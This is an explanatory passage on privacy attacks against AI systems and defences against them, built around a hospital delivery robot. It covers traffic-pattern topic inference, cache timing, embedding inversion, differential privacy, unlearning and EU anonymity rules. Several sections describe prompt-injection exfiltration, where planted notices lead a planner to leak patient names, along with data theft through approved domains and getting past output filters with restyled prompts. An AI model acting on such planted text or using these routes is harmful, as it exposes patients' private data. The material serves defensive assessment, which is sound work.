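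In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the size and timing of the encrypted replies, then tested them on wordings held back from training. Their score combines the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic with the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged. Guessing scores about 50% and a perfect attack 100%. The attack scored above 97% on 17 models, and its lowest score was 71.2%, on an Amazon model.

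The study also projects what would happen if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, it projects that an attacker could find 20% of the target conversations without a single false flag. This projection needs caution, as McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge. For four of those models, the share of correct flags falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half the target conversations. One false flag among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that figure:

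0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,340) ≈ 10.5%.

The 100% therefore probably means that there were no false flags among about 2,340 questions. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%, which would produce 13 false flags in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, if an attacker found 20% of the target conversations, only about 1.5% of the flags would be correct. The attack clearly detects a pattern, but the study doesn't show that it could pick out one rare conversation in a city's internet traffic.

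An eavesdropper on the hospital's Wi-Fi has an easier task. If the planner runs in the cloud, they might need to distinguish only a few dozen kinds of delivery. To test this, the maker can record the encrypted replies for 100 deliveries to each of two wards, train a classifier on some of them to identify the ward, and try it on replies to requests with new wording. Following the robot may reveal as much, so the test matters most when the destination doesn't indicate which medicine is being delivered.

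### Shared caches and stored embeddings

Some AI services save computing time by caching their work on the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply arrives sooner. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which an attacker who shared a cache with other users could send guesses and infer from the response times what those users had typed.

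Suppose the hospital has 2,000 patients and 500 medicines. Guessing the patient and the medicine together could take a million attempts, but confirming the patient's name first reduces this to at most 2,500. The attack is harder in practice, because each guess also enters the cache and some services reuse only long blocks of text.

In 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether AI providers share prompt caches between users by sending identical prompts from different accounts and comparing the response times. They found shared caches at 7 of 17 providers, including OpenAI. The test did not measure how often an attacker could recover a whole prompt. An assessor can repeat it with two accounts and invented patient names.

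The robot's store of old notes has a different weakness. To search the notes by meaning, software converts each one into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The numbers look meaningless, so a hospital may protect them less carefully than the notes.

In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Thirty-two tokens is about 24 words, enough for a typical delivery note. Their method repeatedly guesses a text, calculates its embedding, compares this with the stolen one and corrects the guess, so the attacker needs access to the same embedding model. The method reproduced far fewer long texts exactly, but it also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. The hospital should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the notes, and delete both together.

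### Drawing the robot's data flows

To find where data can leave the system, the assessor draws each part as a box and each data transfer as an arrow. The table lists the delivery robot's main data transfers, assuming its planner runs in the cloud.

| Data flow | Private data | Can an outsider plant text here? | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras to planner | Faces, names on whiteboards | Yes, with a sign | **AI provider** |
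| Requests to planner | Patients' names and medicines | Yes, with a stolen login | **AI provider** |
| Old notes to planner | Past deliveries and their embeddings | Yes, if the robot saved earlier planted text | **Cloud backup** |
| Planner to staff tablets | Names and destinations | Only through the planner | **Links and pictures in messages** |
| Robot to maker's cloud | Video, maps, logs and passwords | Only through the planner | **Maker's staff and contractors** |
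| Planner to lifts and doors | Destinations and door passwords | Only through the planner | None outside the hospital |

Bold entries mark where private data and an outward channel meet. The three conditions can be met in different rows. For example, a notice seen by the cameras can cause names from the requests to leak through a tablet. The first three rows are entry points, and the table has four different outward channels, so there are 12 routes to test.

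*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates part of this work. It combines LINDDUN, an established method with seven categories of privacy threat, with a collection of attacks on AI models, such as membership inference and model inversion. For each flow, the user enters the source, the destination, the type of data, its sensitivity and the stage of the system's life. The tool looks up the seven most relevant entries in its collections, and a language model uses them to list possible threats with reasons. For a flow in a face-login system, one listed threat was that someone could reconstruct faces from stored embeddings.

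Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on that face-login system, which had seven flows, and on a simplified self-driving system with 14. Experts had not drawn up a correct list of threats for either system, so they compared the results with those of PILLAR, an existing tool based on LINDDUN, and compared two language models with each other. PriMod4AI found between 77.5% and 85.2% of the threat categories that PILLAR had assigned to the flows. The two models agreed on 78% of threats for the face-login system and 71.5% for the self-driving one, but both can miss the same threat. An assessor should run both models, keep every threat that either one lists, and still check the 12 routes by hand.

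### Planting secrets to find leaks

Moore's method also works on a smaller scale. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that Moore sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the systems that would record any attempt to use it. If someone used a secret, Moore could tell where the leak was. The hospital can put different invented web addresses and passwords in each of the delivery requests, the old notes, the robot's memory and the maker's logs, and wait for someone to try them.

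If nobody uses a planted secret, that is weak evidence of safety, because a thief may copy thousands of secrets and use very few. The hospital should therefore plant hundreds of secrets, and none of the planted passwords should open anything real.

To test whether planted text can cause a leak, the assessor should put up notices containing a request for an invented patient's name and check whether the name reaches a test server. As in the tests of planted orders, the assessor should count changed outputs separately from completed leaks.

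### Which fix stops which leak

| Fix | Theft by planted text | Theft at the AI provider | Traffic patterns | Stolen notes and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the outward channel | Stops it, if no channel remains | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Narrower permissions | Less to steal | Less to steal | No effect | Less to steal |
| Padding traffic | No effect | No effect | Weakens the attack | No effect |
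| Shorter retention | Less to steal | Less to steal, if the provider complies | No effect | Less to steal |
| Processing on the robot | Other channels remain | Stops it | Stops it for the planner's replies | Moves the risk to the robot |

Removing any of the three conditions stops theft by planted text. A delivery robot that has to read signs can't avoid outside text, and it needs some private data to make deliveries. Willison argues that the channel for sending data out is usually the easiest to remove without making a system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits outgoing requests with fixed rules that no AI model evaluates. Planted text can still change ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

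A list of approved addresses works only if an attacker can't receive data at any of them. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. In January 2026, researchers took files from Claude Cowork by uploading them through Anthropic's own approved address to an attacker's account. In 2025, Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers registered. The robot's messages to tablets should therefore contain only plain text from a fixed set of phrases, with no links or pictures.

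An AI model can also check each action. Willison reports that none of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against Anthropic's coding tool in a test Anthropic commissioned. The attacks came from 72 scenarios, so if attempts within a scenario tend to have the same result, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 4%. Attackers can also design new scenarios. In a separate study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused to approve a clearly dangerous action, while the automatic check would have blocked it 89% of the time.

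Narrower permissions reduce what a thief can take. The planner needs only a ward and a drawer number, so a separate program can keep the patient's name. Red Canary, a security company, recommends credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a task requires. These limits matter more now that malware collects AI agents' login tokens and prompt histories from developers' computers, according to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*.

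Padding adds meaningless data so that message lengths reveal less. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, random padding lowered the attack's score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score only from 98.2% to 94.8% on a model, but had a larger effect on most others. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random padding. The robot system can use a stronger defence because nobody is waiting to read the planner's reply word by word. The service can send each plan as one message of fixed length, after a fixed delay.

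Shorter retention limits the damage from a single break-in. At 100 deliveries a day, a break-in can expose 3,000 notes if the hospital keeps them for 30 days, or 36,500 if it keeps them for a year. Shorter retention helps less against an intruder who stays, since someone who copies each note as it arrives has 12,000 after four months. Moore's results show that a provider may ignore a no-storage setting, so a contract alone is not enough.

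Running the planner on the robot prevents leaks through the AI provider, its shared cache and the encrypted replies. The robot then needs a more powerful computer, or a smaller model that may plan less well. Anyone who steals the robot also gets whatever it stores, so the maker should encrypt the storage and keep the key in a chip that won't release it to altered software. If the robot still sends video and logs to the maker's cloud, a visitor may be able to use a notice to get data out that way.

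## Reducing leakage and checking that it worked

The delivery robot's maker can reduce leakage at several stages. Starting before training makes sense because no attack can extract data from a model that never trained on it.

### Collect less

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend deciding precisely what to collect, filtering out certain kinds of data, excluding websites that usually contain such data, and considering synthetic data. Most of this advice also suits a hospital's own records.

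The urgency model needs no names, and a birth year can replace a birth date. Suppose 10,000 patients have birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. About 71% of them would have a birth date that no other patient has, but about 125 patients would share each birth year. For the planner, the maker can replace names and phone numbers in staff messages with placeholders. Software will miss some nicknames and misspellings, so someone should check a sample by hand.

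Synthetic records need the same leakage tests, because a model trained on real patients' data may reproduce some of those patients' details in the records it generates.

### Remove duplicates

Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation caused by repetition. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

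Removing duplicate messages doesn't remove text that recurs in different messages, such as a doctor's phone number at the end of 500 of them. The maker should therefore also search for passages that recur across messages and limit how many records each patient contributes. Deduplication gives little protection to an unusual message that appears only once.

### Restrict the outputs

The urgency model should show staff only the order of deliveries, because LiRA and similar attacks rely on the model's scores. Hiding the scores makes an attack harder but not impossible. Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can infer whether a record was in the training data from the model's final answer alone, by measuring how much the record has to change before the answer changes.

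A filter can also stop the planner from repeating training messages word for word. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues got past such filters by prompting for the same text in a slightly different style, such as with different capitalization.

Neither restriction affects someone who has stolen the model's weights. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that measures on outputs may reduce leaks through queries without reducing the risk from direct access to the model.

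### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a training process outputs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let *D* be a dataset that includes a certain patient, and *D′* the same dataset without that patient. Training involves random choices, so a training process *M* could produce many different models from the same data. The process is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets in either order and every set *S* of possible models,

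*P*(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + *δ*.

A small *ε* (epsilon) means the patient's record makes little difference to the output. *δ* (delta) allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. With 8,000 patients and a *δ* of 1/8,000, a process could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still meet the definition.

Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates a gradient and adjusts the weights. Martín Abadi and colleagues published a private version, DP-SGD, in 2016:

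1. Choose a batch at random, giving every patient the same small chance of being in it.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each patient in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of *σ* × *C* to each value in the total.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the weights.
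6. Update a running account of the privacy spent, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5. With *C* = 1, clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). No patient can then move the total by more than 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Each step still reveals a little, and simply adding up 1,000 steps at *ε* = 0.01 gives an overall *ε* of 10. More exact accounting gives a much lower figure because the losses at different steps vary randomly and partly cancel out.

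The noise in the total doesn't depend on the batch size, so large batches reduce its effect on the average. If *σ* × *C* is 1, the noise in each averaged value is 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 0.0001 for a batch of 10,000. A maker with data from only 8,000 patients can't use such large batches and will lose more accuracy for the same *ε*.

The assessor should also ask what counts as one example. If the program clips each record separately and guarantees *ε* = 1 per record, a patient with 20 admissions is guaranteed only *ε* = 20.

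### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a limit on every membership test. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attacker's test flags the patient as a member. The probability on the left of the formula is then the test's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^*ε* × FPR + *δ*.

With *ε* = 1, *δ* near zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27% of members. This holds even if the attacker knows every other patient's record.

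With *ε* = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all. A second limit comes from applying the definition to the models for which the test does not flag the patient, with the two datasets swapped:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − *δ*) ÷ e^*ε*.

For *ε* = 8 this is 99.97%, so the guarantee would allow an attacker to find almost every member. The table uses the lower of the two limits and assumes *δ* is zero. Its last column is for someone who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient is in the data.

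| *ε* | Most members a test can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest level the 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 19.61 | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

### Why the US census used 19.61

The last row gives *ε* for the 2020 US census redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), its first four trial releases had budgets of 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for housing. It then raised these to 10.3 and 1.9, a total of 12.2. Data users wanted more accurate figures for small places, tribal areas and racial groups, so the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 19.61. Because *ε* is an exponent, the increase from 12.2 to 19.61 weakened the guarantee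 by a factor of e^7.41, or about 1,650.

According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the Bureau's accuracy target was that in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95% of the time. The demographer Steven Ruggles objected that the final value of epsilon would protect very little. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he told News Center Maine.

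Defenders of large values argue that the formula assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker and that the noise can still stop the attacks people actually use. Researchers disagree about whether the census faced a serious attack. According to the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the Bureau used the tables published for 2010 to reconstruct 308,745,538 individual records, each with a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The Bureau reported that about 46% matched a real person on all five. But Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2021 that most of the matches could have happened by chance, because the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing.

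In machine learning, measured leakage is often well below the theoretical limit. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski tested an image model with a guarantee of *ε* = 4 and could demonstrate leakage equivalent to an *ε* of only about 1.8, even with access to the gradients. Other tests that year came close to the limit by letting the attacker insert specially designed gradients and observe every training step. The gap therefore depends partly on the attacker's access, which might be extensive for an intruder in the maker's cloud.

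A large *ε* can be a reasonable choice if strong attacks fail and a smaller one would make the results useless. But the evidence of safety then comes from the tests, which have limits, and the maker shouldn't present it as a mathematical guarantee. A 2023 guide by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues, mostly at Google, treats values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as reasonable. The table shows that a value near 10 guarantees little on its own.

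In June 2026 the US government banned the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Bureau may publish fewer statistics as a result. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) warns that health researchers could lose data they depend on. A hospital that decides not to use noise similarly has to choose between publishing less data and exposing more private information.

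### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's team used batches of about 518,000 sequences to limit the effect of the noise that DP-SGD adds.

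The table compares VaultGemma with Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. All scores are in per cent. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two are average factual-accuracy scores from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
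| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Even so, Sinha and colleagues put private training about five years behind ordinary training. A planner that gets more facts wrong may also plan worse routes, so the maker has to test its safety again after adding noise.

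There is no sign yet of a successor to VaultGemma. The study of factual accuracy, from September 2026, still used it as its privately trained model. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller dataset. It is the more practical option for the robot's maker, who could start with an ordinary language model and use DP-SGD only for the staff messages. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the result "private" would be misleading, because the original training data is not protected in this way.

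Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample, and the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used a harder test of 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt and 9.8% within five attempts. In one case it completed the second half of a 40-character SHA-1 hash. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴.

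These results are consistent with the guarantee, because it covers each copy of a sequence separately and Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times. Five copies at *ε* = 2 give a combined *ε* of 10, which allows almost any leak. Google's random samples would have been mostly text that was repeated much less.

The private training probably helped, though it is hard to tell how much. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained in a similar way but without the noise, completed 10.9% of the passages, but it is about twice VaultGemma's size and larger models tend to memorise more. Diwan and colleagues also got real people's contact details in 2 of 200 replies to simple prompts, but could not confirm that the details came from the training data.

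### What differential privacy leaves exposed

**The model itself.** Noise in training does not stop anyone from stealing or copying the model.

**Properties of the group.** Property inference still works, and an attacker can still guess facts about a patient from a general medical pattern, such as the link between a gene and a warfarin dose.

**Facts in many people's records.** If 30 nurses mention the same patient's diagnosis in their messages, a privacy guarantee that covers each nurse's messages separately does not hide the diagnosis. The maker has to group the messages by the patient they mention, which is difficult when a message mentions several patients.

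The noise protects only the training data, not data supplied during use, such as today's delivery requests, the stored notes or the camera images.

Clipping and noise also create a medical risk because, by design, they make it harder for the model to learn from a few unusual patients. Patients with rare conditions may be the ones whose deliveries are most urgent. The maker should therefore measure accuracy separately for them, since average accuracy could look fine even if theirs is poor.

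### Federated learning

Secure aggregation protects the updates that hospitals send in federated learning by using cryptography to let the maker decode only the sum of the updates. If three hospitals send 0.16, 0.31 and −0.07, the maker learns only the total, 0.40.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates without changing their total, so the final model can still memorise a patient's record. DP-SGD limits this, but the hospitals must decide whether to protect each patient or each hospital. Hiding the presence of one patient among 50,000 requires far less noise than hiding one hospital among ten. A guarantee for each patient is therefore more practical, although the model may still reveal something about each hospital as a whole.

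### Unlearning a patient's record

A patient may ask the hospital to delete a record after the model has trained on it. Deleting it from the database doesn't change the model. The dependable solution is to retrain the model without the record.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that takes less computation in 2019. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one patient's data means retraining one model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. But each model learns from less data, so the combined answers may be less accurate.

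Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never trained on the data. This takes much less computation, but the information often remains in the weights. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain material. Models treated with methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of it. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights as four-bit numbers. The same could happen if the maker compressed the planner to fit the robot's computer.

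Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried a different attack that year. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about other facts from the same set. On those questions, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Both studies concerned facts and passages, not single patient records, but they show that a model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that the information was deleted.

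Even exact deletion can leak information about the deleted record. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after the deletion can compare them, and the difference depends largely on that record. Martin Bertran and colleagues showed in 2024 that this comparison can reveal the record almost perfectly for simple linear models. The maker should therefore delete records in groups and restrict access to old versions of the model.

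### Auditing with planted records

A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on leakage if the software follows the proof. *JAX-Privacy* notes that this is hard to achieve and to check, because the parts of the training program have to fit together exactly. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published program with a claimed *ε* of 0.21 and showed that the true value was at least 2.79.

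An audit works from the other direction by measuring how much a real attack can learn:

1. The maker invents 2,000 unusual patient records and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in training.
2. After training, a tester who doesn't know the results of the coin tosses runs the strongest available membership attack.
3. The maker compares the flags with the coin tosses and calculates the smallest *ε* that could explain the result.

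Rearranging the earlier formula gives

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*) ÷ FPR).

Suppose the coin puts 1,000 records in training and leaves out another 1,000, and the attack flags 100 of the first group and 5 of the second. The rates are 10% and 0.5%, so *ε* appears to be at least ln(20), or about 3.0. But the number of false flags could be that low by chance. With cautious estimates of 8.2% and 1.16%, the lower limit on *ε* is about 1.95.

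This result would disprove a claim of *ε* = 1 but would be consistent with *ε* = 8. The true value could be well above 1.95, because a better attack might raise the audit's lower bound. If the proof gives an upper bound of 8, the true value is between 1.95 and 8.

The simple calculation also assumes that the attack's results for different records are independent, which may not be true when all the records are in one training run. Steinke and colleagues' method accounts for this possible dependence. Without it, the maker would have to train many models, as in the membership tests.

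The planted records should be unusual, because ordinary ones are harder to detect and would make the leakage look smaller. If the guarantee is per patient, some invented patients should have many admissions. The maker should also audit the whole process, including any later fine-tuning and compression. VaultGemma's tokenizer came from Google's ordinary models, so an audit of DP-SGD alone would not have covered every step.

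### When European authorities treat a model as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model. The EDPB decided in Opinion 28/2024 that turning records into weights does not automatically make a model anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and an insignificant risk that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the maker or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

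A model designed to provide personal data from its training, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, authorities look at how the maker chose and reduced the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. The opinion sets no maximum *ε* or required score. It stresses that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

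A model that only hospital staff can query may need less testing than one anyone can download, but the maker still has to consider leaks and unintended uses. It also has to document the tests, the likely attackers and the remaining risks. If the documents don't support the claim that the model contains no personal data, the authority can find that the maker has breached the GDPR's accountability rules. Meeting Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't prove that claim, because a secure model can still contain personal data.

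In July 2026 the EDPB adopted more detailed draft guidance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) use three criteria:

- No person has a unique combination of values in the data.
- Nobody can link the data to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can use the data to infer something meaningful about a specific person.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. The third criterion matters most for AI models. Under the guidelines, prompting a model for new information about a particular person could violate it. To check whether an inference depends on someone's record, an assessor can compare the results with and without that record, much as the definition of differential privacy does. If the inference is equally accurate without the record, it doesn't count against the model.

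An attack can count even if it succeeds against only one person, as long as the attacker can tell which of many guesses is correct. This is another reason for the maker to report the probability that a flag is correct.

These guidelines are not final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) says the public could comment until 30 October. The law may also change through the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

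The hospital should treat the urgency model as personal data, with the same access controls as the patient records, until the maker can prove that the model is anonymous. Even if an authority accepted that it was, the GDPR would apply to the names and medicines that staff enter every day.
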